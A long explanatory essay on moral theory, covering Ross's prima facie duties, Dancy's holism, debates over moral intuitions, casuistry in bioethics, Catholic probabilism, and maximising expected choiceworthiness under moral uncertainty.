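A philosopher can rely on intuition and still reject Ross's list. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, Ross's main opponent, thought it immediately evident that an act is right if and only if it produces the most good, and like Ross he thought that no proof was possible. He also believed that pleasure is only one of several things that are good in themselves. Both men thought ethics must start from intuitions, but they disagreed about how many basic duties there are.

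In the case where breaking a promise produces 1,001 units of good and keeping it produces 1,000, Moore's allies said that the totals leave out the effect on trust. If keeping the promise adds 50 units by strengthening people's confidence in promises, and breaking it loses 50, the totals become 1,050 for keeping it and 951 for breaking it. Ross replied that we can always increase the benefit of breaking it. If that benefit is 1,101 units, breaking the promise leads by one unit even after we subtract the damage to trust, and it still seems wrong. He also imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has made a promise to the other. Breaking it can't weaken anyone else's confidence in promises, but Ross thought the duty remains.

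In 1932, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, W. A. Pickard-Cambridge challenged Ross with examples of promises that seem to lose all their force. Chuck promises to replace a string on Peter's violin by tomorrow afternoon, but Peter then falls ill and can never play again. Anne promises a poor man $100 in six months, but he wins the lottery before she pays. Moore's theory easily explains why neither promise seems to matter any more, since keeping it would do little or no good. Ross had to say that the first promise had an unspoken condition that Peter could still play, and the second that the man was still poor. This is plausible, but a critic can ask why we read those conditions into the promises, if not because keeping the promises would otherwise be pointless.

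### Is Ross's weighing a sum?

"The greatest balance" sounds like the result of a calculation. *Particular Reasons* (Berker, 2007) reads Ross as adding the weights of everything that counts for an act and subtracting the weights of everything that counts against it. If every broken promise weighed 200 units and the other duties had fixed weights too, Ross's theory would be an additive utility function with five inputs. Each person would need a separate function, as Abe did, because a promise binds only the person who made it.

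But Ross did not think the weights were fixed. He thought a promise to visit a sick friend binds us more than a promise to go to the theatre, and an explicit promise more than a casual one. He also denied that any general rules determine how strong a duty is in a given case. We could still add his distinctions to the formula, perhaps with 50 units for the theatre and 500 for the sick friend, but if Ross was right, every such number has to come from a judgement about the case, as the 200 units did.

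### Dancy's holism

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks that even Ross made morality too regular. He rejects what he calls the kitchen-scale model, in which a reason has the same weight whatever other reasons are present, just as a kilogram of butter weighs a kilogram whatever else is on the scale. He favours *holism*, the view that a feature can count for an act in one case but count against it in another, or not count at all.

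*Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a seminar handout, lists some of Dancy's examples. The handout includes these:

- That an act would give you pleasure usually counts in its favour, but a boy's pleasure in squashing worms counts against squashing them.
- That you borrowed a book from someone is usually a reason to return it to him, but not if he stole it from a library.
- That you promised to do something is usually a reason to do it, but not if you promised under duress.

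Holism allows the inputs of a function to interact. Let e be the amount of enjoyment an act gives, and let c be 1 if the enjoyment comes from cruelty and 0 if it doesn't. We can then score the enjoyment as:

v = e − 2ec

Five units of enjoyment from a swim score 5, while five units from squashing worms score −5, because the interaction term subtracts 10. Enjoyment therefore lowers the score in the second case, which the standard multiplicative formula for welfare and liberty did not allow.

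Promises need more terms. Let p be 1 if an act keeps a promise, and d be 1 if the promiser was under duress. The score 200p − 200pd gives an ordinary promise 200 units and a forced one nothing. But suppose a magistrate threatens to jail a violent man unless he promises to stay away from his wife. He promises under duress, yet the promise surely binds him. If l is 1 when the threat is lawful, we can write:

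v = 200p − 200pd + 200pdl

The last term restores the 200 units. Someone might then think of an unjust law, which would require a fourth letter and another term.

Three yes-or-no features allow seven possible terms, ten allow 1,023 and twenty allow more than a million. But with enough interaction terms, a formula can match any pattern of verdicts about a finite list of such features, so holism alone doesn't rule one out. Dancy also needs to show that the list of relevant features never ends.

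### Does the list of exceptions end?

Dancy defends *particularism*, which in its original form holds that no finite set of exceptionless principles captures morality. He argues that every condition on a reason may have conditions of its own. If we try to write them all into the principle, it will grow until it describes the whole situation, or at least until it is too long to use. Even if the list of conditions did end, he sees no reason why it had to. He adds that reasons for belief behave the same way. Seeing something that looks red is normally a reason to believe that it is red, but not after you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red. He finds it incredible that moral reasons should follow a different logic.

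The handout replies that it is hard to think of more than three or four such conditions for any of Dancy's examples. A defender of principles can also say that Dancy has described only part of each reason. The full reason is that you promised freely, or that you borrowed the book from its rightful owner, and the full reason always counts. This works well for the book example, but if the full reason had to mention dozens of conditions, the same reason would hardly ever arise twice.

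Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge are *generalists*, who think morality is best understood through principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), they reply to Dancy that the exceptions may themselves follow rules. They think Kant held such a view: a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only if the moral law permits it. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge disagree. If being good simply is being a pleasure without malice, for example, it is no accident that malicious pleasures are not good.

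They also argue that wise people can judge new cases reliably, which they could not do unless a finite number of considerations and exceptions followed a pattern. Critics respond that we learn a great deal about other subjects without finding principles that hold in every case, and that even a wise person may fail in a completely unfamiliar situation. The critics seem right. Good judgement in familiar cases requires some regularity, but a rule that works well for small reforms may fail badly for large ones, as the woman who multiplied welfare by liberty showed.

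Neither particularists nor generalists deny that a table of correct verdicts exists. Most philosophers accept that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, so each complete description of a situation has one set of correct verdicts. Whether those verdicts fit a utility function depends on conditions such as those Brown identified. Even if they do, the table could be infinitely long, and both sides deny that it would explain anything. Dancy's argument therefore challenges the explanatory claim and the hope of a usable formula, but not the construction claim.

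### What is left of a reason?

Dancy also denies that we can always find an act's overall status by adding up the reasons for and against it. In *A Holist Balance Scale*, Tucker (2022) gives an example in which benefiting Bert alone weighs 10 units, benefiting Ernie alone also weighs 10, and benefiting both weighs 18. The weights don't seem to add up. But if context can change a weight, each benefit could weigh only 9 when the other is present, for a total of 18. Tucker therefore thinks that holism protects addition from counterexamples.

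He is willing to work backwards from verdicts about which acts are permissible to the weights that would explain them, and compares this to ordinary scientific reasoning. The comparison holds only if we can use the weights to judge new cases. Astronomers can infer a planet's mass from one orbit and use it to predict another, but we can't use a moral weight inferred from one promise to judge the next unless the weight stays the same or changes in some regular way.

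Berker makes a similar objection to particularism, using an analogy with gravity. The pull of one body on another depends only on their masses and the distance between them, and the separate pulls add up to a total force. If the pull between two bodies could change without any rule whenever a third body moved, and no rule governed how the pulls combined, we could no longer explain what it means for one body to pull another. Berker thinks that we likewise couldn't explain what a "reason" is if no finite rule determined which features count or how they combine. A particularist could either keep one kind of regularity, and so accept some principles, or stop describing morality in terms of separate reasons.

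### No rule for priority

Ross doesn't face Berker's objection, because he thinks a promise always counts in favour of keeping it. The usual complaint against him is that he gives no rule for deciding between conflicting duties. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a philosopher should look for "unity of principle, and consistency of method". Rawls called an intuitionist account of justice "half a conception", because without some reasonable way to weigh the principles, people who disagree soon run out of arguments.

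Ross answered that his opponents were no better off. Moore had to compare knowledge with pleasure, and could only offer an opinion about which was the greater good. This is a fair reply to Moore, but it is weaker against someone who thinks only pleasure matters. As Ross pointed out, that person still can't trace all the effects of an act, but they know which effects to look for. If two of Ross's followers agree on every fact about the accident and still disagree about whether to stop, they may have nothing more to investigate.

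Ross thought that not harming people is generally more binding than helping them, and that the duties of fidelity, reparation and gratitude generally outweigh the duty to do good. David McNaughton argues in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* that much of this follows just from treating the duties as distinct. If we kill one person to save another, the life lost roughly cancels out the life saved, so beneficence doesn't favour either option, and even a weak duty not to harm is enough to decide the matter.

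McNaughton also considers a stronger kind of priority, under which no amount of good could justify the most serious breaches of a duty. He finds this unattractive for promises but more plausible for killing an innocent child. Such a priority would bring back something like an absolute ban, along with the problem of the two skiers who may or may not be murderers.

Rawls avoided weighing his principles of justice against each other by putting them in strict order, with basic rights always coming before the distribution of wealth. But a trivial violation of someone's rights might bring enormous benefits to the worst-off. If those benefits would justify the violation, the strict order is wrong, and we have to weigh rights against distribution.

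### A heap of duties?

In 1931 the Oxford philosopher H. W. B. Joseph objected that our obligations are not "a heap of unrelated obligations". McNaughton replies that Ross's theory has more structure than its critics noticed, because the basic duties explain many others. Lying is usually wrong because it harms the person we deceive and breaks the implicit promise to speak truthfully. When a family plays Cheat, a card game in which everyone has to lie, neither reason applies, so lying is not wrong. The duty to obey the law similarly rests on gratitude for what the state has provided, an implicit promise to obey, and the good that laws do. Under a very bad government, the last reason disappears, so the duty is weaker.

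This structure also allows argument about which duties belong on the list. We can shorten it by showing that one duty is a case of another, as Ross did with self-improvement, or lengthen it by finding a duty that the others can't explain. The basic duties remain separate, but a theory can be systematic even if its basic principles are separate, as Euclid's geometry is with its five axioms.

A critic might ask why there are just these five duties. Audi suggests that they could all follow from a deeper principle, such as Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same rule. We might then know the duties both by reflecting on them directly and by deriving them from that principle. McNaughton agrees that this is possible but wonders whether duties that share one source would still be distinct. Ross was content without a deeper principle, because "loyalty to the facts is worth more than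 a symmetrical architectonic".

### Where do intuitions come from?

Peter Singer in 2005 and Joshua Greene in 2008 argued that we should not trust many of the intuitions behind views like Ross's. According to Freiman's *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* (2015), they trace these intuitions to emotions that helped our ancestors survive and cooperate. On their account, people recoil from pushing a man off a footbridge because hitting and shoving have been dangers since ancient times, but flipping a switch does not provoke the same reaction. Anger at cheats deters cheating, so people punish even when it does no good. It would be a remarkable coincidence if feelings that evolved to help our ancestors reproduce also matched the moral truth.

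People seem to judge the push and the switch differently because they are reacting to physical force, rather than following a sound principle such as not using a person as a means. In a third version of the case, the switch sends the trolley round a loop, where a large man's body stops it before it reaches the five. Most people still approve of this, even though it uses him as a means.

Bammel (2024), in *Greene’s dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind*, distinguishes two arguments in Greene's later work. The direct argument is that whether someone uses physical force is morally irrelevant, so it shouldn't affect our judgements. But no experiment can show that a factor is morally irrelevant, since that is itself a moral judgement. And even if Greene is right, we don't have to approve of pushing the man off the footbridge; we could disapprove of flipping the switch instead.

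In his indirect argument, Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Emotional reactions are the automatic settings, which work well in familiar situations. Unfamiliar moral problems need the manual mode, slow and deliberate reasoning, which Greene thinks tends to favour consequentialist answers. He counts almost any question on which people's intuitions conflict as unfamiliar.

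But reasoning needs premises. To conclude that we should push the man, we have to assume that each death is bad, that every life counts equally, and that we should minimise the number of deaths even by killing. These are intuitions too, as Moore accepted. Singer answers that some intuitions, such as that five deaths are worse than one, come from reason and not from our evolutionary past. This is plausible for the idea that a stranger's life matters as much as a cousin's, because evolution would hardly favour it. It is less plausible for the idea that pain is bad, because evolution favours animals that avoid pain. Equal concern for everyone also doesn't imply that we should maximise anything, since Kant accepted that everyone counts equally but didn't think morality was about maximising.

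The psychological evidence for Greene's theory has also weakened. Quinlan and Cohen point out that Greene's first brain-imaging study found differences between kinds of dilemma, not between people who gave consequentialist answers and people who didn't. He had also reported that people were slow to approve of acts like the push, as if they first had to overcome an emotion. A later analysis traced this result to a few dilemmas in which hardly anyone approved of the act.

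In another experiment that Quinlan and Cohen describe, people gave a quick first answer and then a considered one. In about 74 per cent of the pairs of answers, people favoured saving the larger number both times, while in 11 per cent they switched to it after reflection. A study of more than 1,400 people found that neither time pressure nor a distracting task made them less willing to sacrifice one person to save more.

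These findings count against the claim that consequentialist judgements are distinctively slow and deliberate, and so against the indirect argument. They don't show that the other intuitions are reliable, since evolution could have shaped slow judgements as well as fast ones. Ross suspected that some strong moral feelings were "relics of a bygone system of totems and fetishes", but he thought we should give up a conviction only when it conflicts with others that survive reflection better. A doubtful origin is a reason to examine an intuition more carefully, but it doesn't show that it is false.

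Freiman argues that utilitarians need some of these intuitions even if Singer and Greene are right about where they come from. Suppose a passenger runs off without paying a $20 taxi fare. Pursuing him would cost the driver more than $20, and she could do more good by working an extra hour and giving the money to charity. But if every driver let cheats go for this reason, more passengers would run off, and everyone would be worse off. Freiman concludes that utilitarians should want drivers to believe that cheats really deserve punishment, not just that this belief is useful. A driver who thought the belief was only useful would let the passenger go whenever that seemed to do more good.

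## How does reasoning from cases work?

Casuistry gives people a procedure for deciding between conflicting duties, which Ross did not. They find a similar case in which the answer is clear, then ask whether the differences between the cases matter. Rabbis and Roman lawyers argued this way, and Catholic priests, who had to decide how much penance each sin deserved, made it a specialised skill. *Notes on Moral Theology* (Spohn, 1993) dates its mature period to between 1556 and 1656. The word later came to mean clever excuse-making, and the bioethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin tried to restore casuistry's reputation in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988).

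Jonsen and Toulmin think moral knowledge starts with particular cases. Even a small child can recognise a plain example of cruelty or unfairness. Moral rules come from such examples and hold with certainty only in typical conditions. In a passage quoted in Tallmon's *Casuistry* (2001), they compare a moral argument to a rope made of many strands. The argument can still hold if it loses one strand, whereas a chain of deductions fails if one link breaks.

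### From a clear case to a disputed one

The old casuists never wrote down their method, so Jonsen later worked out the steps from their practice. Arras (1994), in *Principles and Particularity*, gives an example that we can use to illustrate each step. The medical director of a nursing home wants to study why patients with Alzheimer's disease refuse to eat. The question is whether he may watch and film them at meals when they can't give informed consent.

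1. *Topics.* Jonsen examines every clinical case under four headings: the medical facts, the patient's preferences, the quality of the patient's life, and the wider context, such as family, money and law. Here the patients are eating too little, nobody can find out whether they would agree to take part, and being filmed might upset them.
2. *Circumstances.* The casuist asks who is involved, what they are doing, when, where, why, how and by what means.
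3. *Maxims.* These are short rules that give the case its moral character. "Don't experiment on people without their consent" conflicts here with "Find out how to help your patients".
4. *Paradigm.* This is a case of the same type in which one maxim clearly applies and hardly anyone would dispute the verdict. Arras uses the Nazi doctors who exposed prisoners to lethal cold to study hypothermia.
5. *Comparison.* The casuist asks how far the new case differs from the paradigm, and whether the differences matter.

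| | Hypothermia experiments | Feeding study |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Prisoners from persecuted groups | Patients with Alzheimer's disease |
| What | Lethal exposure to cold | Watching and filming meals |
| Where | Nazi camps | A regulated nursing home with a research review board |
| When | Between capture and execution | After patients lose the capacity to consent, with their families' consent and an ethics committee's approval |

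Arras concludes that the study may be so unlike the paradigm that the director may go ahead without the patients' consent.

Jonsen would also line up other cases between these two. In 1963, doctors at a Brooklyn hospital injected live cancer cells into 22 frail patients without telling them what was in the syringe. The doctors did not expect the cells to harm anyone, and the experiment was less extreme than those in the Nazi camps, but it was still clearly wrong. Filming a meal is less invasive than an injection, and the director is not deceiving the families. If he also wanted to take blood every day, or to pass a tube through each patient's nose, his study would look more like the one in Brooklyn, but the method has no step for determining exactly when it would become wrong.

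The casuist has to use judgement well before that point. Someone who started from a different paradigm case, such as a home that lets its patients starve without trying to find out why, could see the study as a duty. The casuist also has to decide how much each difference matters. How much the need for consent counts, for example, depends on the details of each case.

How a case is described also affects how people judge it. Arras tells the story of one hospital patient twice. In the first version, a drug user with HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis keeps wandering the corridors, where he could infect other people, and the question is whether to lock him in his room. In the second, his room is freezing, the hospital is short of blankets, and he left the room to look for a television and a telephone that staff had promised him but never brought. The nurses took his clothes, and a guard handcuffed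 him to the bed. He refused painful injections of one drug but accepted it through a drip. The danger to other people is the same in both versions, but only the second gives a reason to try a warmer room before handcuffs.

### What did the commissioners agree about?

Jonsen and Toulmin's main evidence that people reason this way comes from the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. Congress set it up in 1974 after several research scandals. In the worst, at Tuskegee in Alabama, government doctors had deceived hundreds of Black men with syphilis for forty years and left them untreated to see how the disease developed. *The Belmont Report*, the Commission's statement of principles, lists Jonsen as a member, and Toulmin worked on the staff.

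Toulmin recalled that the eleven commissioners usually agreed about what to recommend, even in detail, but not about why. *The Value of Consensus* (Benjamin, 1995) quotes him as saying that the Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones. Jonsen and Toulmin took this as a sign that moral certainty lies in judgements about cases. In a 2004 interview for the US health department (HHS), Toulmin added that the commissioners could compare harder cases with Tuskegee, which was undoubtedly wrong.

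The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who also worked for the Commission, gives a different account in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994). He points out that Congress had told the Commission to look for basic ethical principles, and that the Commission chose three. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires weighing risks against benefits, and justice governs the selection of subjects. Brock, in *Public Moral Discourse*, also says that the Commission's recommendations rested on general principles. According to Galt, in *An Interview with Tom Beauchamp, Early Bioethics Innovator*, Beauchamp wrote most of *The Belmont Report*, so he was hardly neutral, but neither were Jonsen and Toulmin.

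The two accounts are partly compatible, because Toulmin and Beauchamp mean different things by "principle". A Catholic and a humanist can agree that research requires consent while disagreeing about whether human dignity comes from God. Toulmin is describing the deeper disagreement, while Beauchamp's three principles are at the level where the commissioners agreed. The order of events slightly favours Toulmin's account, since the Commission spent its first four months on research involving fetuses and did not finish its statement of principles until 1978. But the commissioners could have relied on shared principles before writing them down.

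Other committees have had the opposite experience. Benjamin describes a hospital ethics committee that spent two years trying to decide whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses could refuse lifesaving blood transfusions. It never agreed on a rule, so it described the competing principles and left the decision to patients and their doctors.

Braunack-Mayer (2001) argues in *Casuistry as bioethical method* that the Commission is also weak evidence about how ordinary people think. Its members were mostly specialists dealing with unusual problems, and our only account of how they reasoned is Jonsen and Toulmin's. Braunack-Mayer interviewed 15 family doctors in South Australia about ethical problems in their work. The 13 usable interviews contained 84 anecdotes, 49 of which illustrated a rule. For instance, one doctor said that he never told patients how long they had to live, and described a woman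 who was still alive two and a half years after a hospital gave her a few months.

The doctors compared cases much as Jonsen describes, but mostly without paradigms, the public cases that people have argued over for years and that a casuist needs. Instead they used private memories that few colleagues had heard or questioned. Braunack-Mayer concludes that casuistry plays some part in everyday moral thinking, but a smaller one than its defenders would like.

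### Beauchamp's defence of principles

Beauchamp and James Childress had already built a popular approach to medical ethics on four principles: respect for autonomy, not causing harm, doing good, and justice. These principles work like Ross's prima facie duties. Beauchamp accepts much of what casuists say about cases but thinks they still need principles.

Beauchamp argues that facts alone can't tell us what someone ought to do. Suppose one person will die without another's bone marrow. To conclude that the second person ought to donate, we also need a value premise, such as that people ought to donate bone marrow to save lives. Paradigm cases need a value premise too. The hypothermia experiments can guide us only if we know what made them wrong. Otherwise, we might conclude that nobody should study the effects of cold. Beauchamp thinks that what casuists call maxims are simply principles.

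Brock similarly argues that someone who objects to euthanasia because it deliberately kills an innocent person is relying on a feature that other killings share. She must either object to those killings too or explain why they are different, and both responses take her beyond the original case. A particularist such as Dancy would reply that the same feature can count differently elsewhere, but the objector would still have to say what makes the difference.

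These arguments succeed against the most radical casuists, who treat principles as only summaries of verdicts already reached, but they don't show that we know the principles before we judge cases. Taken literally, the premise about bone marrow would require people to donate even if it would probably kill them. Thinking about such a case leads us to reject that requirement and narrow the principle.

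Beauchamp accepts this and thinks we have to make principles more specific as problems arise. For example, a doctor who does research has duties to both present and future patients, and these can conflict. We might start by forbidding her to experiment on her own patients, then find cases in which everyone would benefit if she did, and so allow it if she tells them about the conflict. Beauchamp's method is *reflective equilibrium*, adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they agree. Arras thinks moderate casuists could accept the same method, so the two sides differ mainly in emphasis.

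### Probabilism

Casuists also needed a rule for cases where experts disagreed. In 1577 the Spanish theologian Bartolomé de Medina proposed *probabilism*, the rule that one may act on a probable opinion even if the opposite opinion is more probable. "Probable" here meant supported by good arguments or by the authority of learned writers, so a probable opinion could still be more likely false than true.

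Suppose a merchant wants to charge interest on a loan at a time when the Church forbids usury. Most theologians think his contract is usurious, but several respected ones argue that the interest only compensates him for risk. Whether he may go ahead depends on how much support the permissive opinion needs:

| Rule | Support needed for the permissive opinion | May he charge interest? |
|---|---|---|
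| Tutiorism | So strong that it is practically certain | No |
| Probabiliorism | Stronger than the support for the opposite | No |
| Equiprobabilism | About as strong as the support for the opposite | No |
| Probabilism | Solid, even if weaker than the support for the opposite | Yes |
| Laxism | Any at all, however slight | Yes |

The main argument for probabilism was that a doubtful law does not bind. If serious scholars can't agree that a contract is forbidden, it seems unfair to blame the merchant for signing it. Strict rules can also lead people to blame themselves needlessly. Toulmin mentions that medieval writers called this "scrupulosity" and regarded it as a sin. Under tutiorism, anyone who could imagine an objection to an act would have to give it up.

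Probabilists did not apply their rule to doubts about dangerous facts. A hunter who isn't sure whether the shape in the bushes is a deer or a man must not shoot, however good his reasons for thinking it is a deer. But when the doubt was about what the law forbids, the basic rule did not depend on how serious a mistake would be, unlike many modern rules for moral uncertainty.

Blaise Pascal attacked the Jesuit casuists in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57). He quoted writers who held that a single learned author could make an opinion probable, and that a priest must forgive a penitent who had followed such an opinion, even if the priest thought it false. Authors disagreed about almost everything, so a sinner could usually find one who permitted what he wanted. Pascal's examples included excuses for breaking a fast and for killing a man over a slap in the face.

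Suppose 20 authors each have an independent one-in-ten chance of approving an act that is wrong. The chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. If one author's approval is enough to make an act permissible, most wrong acts would count as permissible, even though each author is right nine times out of ten.

This counts against a low standard for "well supported" more than against probabilism itself. A probabilist could insist on several independent authors and arguments that survive criticism. The Church condemned both extremes. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI rejected the claim that people may follow an opinion with only the slightest probability, and in 1690 Alexander VIII rejected the claim that they may not follow even the most probable one. In 1923, in a passage that Spohn quotes, Pius XI said that where the best Catholic authors disagree, people may follow the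 opinion that seems to them nearer the truth. Probabilism also lets them follow an opinion they think is probably false.

Comparing cases also doesn't commit anyone to probabilism. A casuist can compare a loan with clear examples of usury and fair trade, and still refuse to approve it unless the better argument supports it. But Beauchamp thinks casuistry declined after 1650 for a deeper reason, which is that people saw it could justify opposite conclusions. He thinks the new casuistry will fail in the same way unless it has stable principles to support it.

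### Who chooses the paradigms?

People can easily reach opposite conclusions by starting from different clear cases, even when neither comparison is obviously unfair. If doctors remove a feeding tube from a patient who will never wake up, someone who compares this to starving a person will call it killing, while someone who compares it to withdrawing a useless treatment will call it mercy.

The medical ethicist Carson Strong answers that this is a problem only for a casuist who uses one paradigm at a time. In his version, we list the main options and the ways cases of this type can differ. For each option, we then find a clear case in which it would be right, and ask which of these cases the present one resembles most.

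We can apply this to the question the ethics committee couldn't resolve. If an adult Witness who isn't pregnant refuses blood, her doctors should respect her wishes. If a Witness's newborn needs blood and the parents refuse, the doctors should give it anyway. A woman who is six weeks pregnant seems closer to the first case. A week before birth, the fetus is much more like the newborn, but the doctors would have to force the transfusion on the mother, which they don't have to do with a newborn. With Strong's method, neither side can hide the other's best comparison, and both can see exactly where they disagree. They can't use it to work out how much the forced transfusion matters.

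Even an agreed paradigm can be wrong. Beauchamp quotes the English physician Thomas Percival, who wrote in 1803 that it would be "a gross and unfeeling wrong" to tell a patient a truth that might kill him. A casuist of the time could have taken kind deception as a clear case of good medicine and reasoned from it to other cases. Nor did everyone see the Tuskegee study as clearly wrong, since its doctors published reports on it in medical journals for decades. In *Casuistry and Modern Ethics*, Richard Miller lists "ideological blindness" among the traditional charges against casuists.

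Other cases can correct a prejudice, especially if someone new tells the story. To explain why patients should always be informed, one doctor Braunack-Mayer interviewed described a friend with bowel cancer, whose own doctor had sent him for a test without saying what it was for. The friend was furious when he found out. But such a story can persuade only people who think the patient's anger matters. A doctor who regarded Black patients as less important could have heard about the Tuskegee study from one of the men in it and still not have seen that it was wrong. To correct him, we would have to argue for the general principle that race is irrelevant.

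Casuistry shares this difficulty with reasoning from principles, since a prejudiced society will also write prejudiced principles or apply good ones only to some people. But stating a principle has the advantage that critics can hold people to it in cases those people would rather not think about.

### When there is no clear case

New technology often raises questions for which there is no paradigm case. Even when there is one, people who agree about it may disagree about cases further from it. Tallmon describes Jonsen's example about life support, in which the clear case is a patient whose brain is dead, since nobody has a duty to treat a corpse. Next come patients in a persistent vegetative state, and then patients with diminished mental capacity. People disagree more the further a case is from brain death.

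Sometimes a disputed case becomes a paradigm. In 1976 a New Jersey court allowed the father of Karen Ann Quinlan, who was in a persistent vegetative state, to have her ventilator turned off. After years of public argument, Jonsen could cite her case as one that clarified others. But we can't use a case as a paradigm until people have reached some agreement about it, so the first doctors to face a new kind of case have to decide without a paradigm.

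Sometimes the two sides can't agree on what to compare. In the 1980s a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock had to decide whether scientists could experiment on human embryos. People who gave an embryo the same status as an adult opposed all such research, while others thought an embryo mattered much less and pointed to the medical benefits. The committee recommended allowing research for the first 14 days after fertilisation. Benjamin calls this a compromise because members could support it without changing their moral views, so a casuist can't treat the 14-day limit as a shared judgement about a clear case.

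### Comparing cases and fitting a function

Comparing cases looks very different from calculating a score, but we can turn it into a calculation. Suppose we rate studies done without the patients' consent by how much harm they do, from 0 to 10. We give each clear case a verdict of 1 if the study was permissible and −1 if it was wrong. The score for a new study is then the average of these verdicts, with closer cases counting for more:

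v = (v1/d1 + v2/d2 + …) / (1/d1 + 1/d2 + …)

Here v1 is the verdict on the first clear case, and d1 is the difference in harm between that case and the new one. In this example, the clear cases are a harmless study at 0, which was permissible (a verdict of 1), and the hypothermia experiments at 10, which were wrong (−1). If the feeding study is at 2, it scores (1/2 − 1/8)/(1/2 + 1/8), or 0.6, and we approve it. If we add the Brooklyn injections at 3, with a verdict of −1, the feeding study's score falls to about −0.4 and we reject it.

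The casuist would object that the Brooklyn doctors did wrong mainly by deceiving their patients, so their experiment is less like the feeding study than the ratings suggest. We can correct this by including deception in the distance between cases, but then we have to choose weights again, because we must decide how much deception counts compared with harm.

Any fixed rule for measuring likeness therefore gives us a function, so casuistry is no objection to the construction claim. The casuist denies that we could fix the rule in advance. She decides which differences matter as she considers each case, and she is surer that the Brooklyn doctors did wrong than she is of any measure of likeness.

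The two methods also differ in how far a correction spreads. Adding the Brooklyn case reverses the verdict on the feeding study, but a study at 9 only moves from −0.80 to −0.83. With a weighted sum, raising the penalty for lack of consent would lower the score of every study without consent by the same amount. A casuist can therefore correct one mistake with little effect on her verdicts about very different cases, though she may also miss a lesson that applies to all of them.

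A formula produces a number even when the case being judged is unlike any clear case. It would score the case of the pregnant Jehovah's Witness as readily as a broken promise, and we couldn't tell from the number that it was a guess. A casuist who looks for a close comparison and can't find one at least knows that she is guessing.

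## What should someone do who is unsure which moral view is right?

A woman has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. On Friday she learns that a food bank needs a driver that day, or half its parcels will arrive late. She knows all the relevant facts but can't decide between two moral views. On the duty view, she ought to keep an ordinary promise like this. On the welfare view, she ought to drive, because that would help people most. The Catholic probabilists would have let her follow either view if it had solid support, however serious a mistake might be. Many philosophers who have worked on the problem since 2000 think the seriousness of a mistake should affect her choice.

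### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The best-known proposal treats moral doubt like doubt about the facts. The woman gives each moral view a *credence*, which is her degree of confidence in it from 0 to 1, and then works out the *expected choiceworthiness* of each option:

EC(A) = p1·c1(A) + p2·c2(A) + …

Here p1 is her credence in the first view, and c1(A) is how strongly that view favours option A. She should choose the option with the highest total, which is its expected choiceworthiness. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 in the duty view, on which keeping the promise scores 10 and breaking it scores 0, and 0.4 in the welfare view, on which keeping it scores 0 and breaking it scores 12. Keeping the promise has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6 × 10 = 6, and breaking it has 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, so she should keep it.

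MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue for this rule by analogy. We use the same decision theory whether our doubts concern biology or the weather, so we would need a special reason to use a different one for morality. Moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise, but that isn't reason enough, because the same is true of mathematics. Someone who has no idea what the thousandth digit of π is should still pay up to $1 for a bet that wins $10 if it is a 7.

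They also imagine someone who is certain that she must not eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she would have to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

Another of their examples shows why the size of a possible mistake matters. A doctor has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman, Anne, and a chimpanzee, Charlotte. The doctor is certain that welfare should be added up, but thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count fully or not at all.

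| | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Score if only Anne counts | Score if both count | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug has by far the highest expected score, even though it is slightly wrong on both views. If she followed only one view, she would risk a terrible mistake to gain one or two units. The rule is therefore not a way of deciding which moral view to accept.

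### Whose units?

The duty view's 10 and the welfare view's 12 are on different scales. We could double the welfare view's scores to 0 and 24 without changing any of its verdicts, but breaking the promise would then have an expected choiceworthiness of 9.6, higher than the 6 for keeping it. The woman's decision therefore depends on a common unit, which neither view provides. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* compares the problem to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

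Some comparisons between moral views are easy. MacAskill and Ord imagine a version of utilitarianism that counts everyone's welfare except Richard Nixon's, which surely puts the same value on everybody else as ordinary utilitarianism does. We might therefore look for something that two views value equally and use it as a common unit. Suppose the woman's two views treat a family going hungry for a day as equally bad, but it is a loss of 1 unit on the duty view's scale and 2 on the welfare view's. She should then halve the welfare view's scores, which leaves breaking the promise with only 2.4, well below keeping it.

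This method can give conflicting answers. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with a prioritarian view that takes the square root of each person's welfare. Annie and Betty will each live nine more years if they get a drug. On both views, saving both of them is twice as good as saving one, so we might try using one life saved as the common unit. If each woman has lived 16 years, saving one adds 9 to the utilitarian score and √25 − √16, or 1, to the prioritarian score, so one prioritarian unit is worth nine utilitarian ones. But if each has lived 64 years, saving one adds 9 to the utilitarian score and only about 0.54 to the prioritarian score, so one prioritarian unit is worth about 16.5 utilitarian ones.

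MacAskill and colleagues suggest that there is a scale of choiceworthiness independent of any moral view. Many philosophers think an object has a mass in itself, not just relative to other objects, and an option might likewise have a degree of choiceworthiness in itself. The welfare view that scores driving at 12 and the one that scores it at 24 would then be different views, and the woman would have to divide her credence between them. If she gives each 0.2, breaking the promise scores 2.4 + 4.8 = 7.2, which is higher than the score for keeping it.

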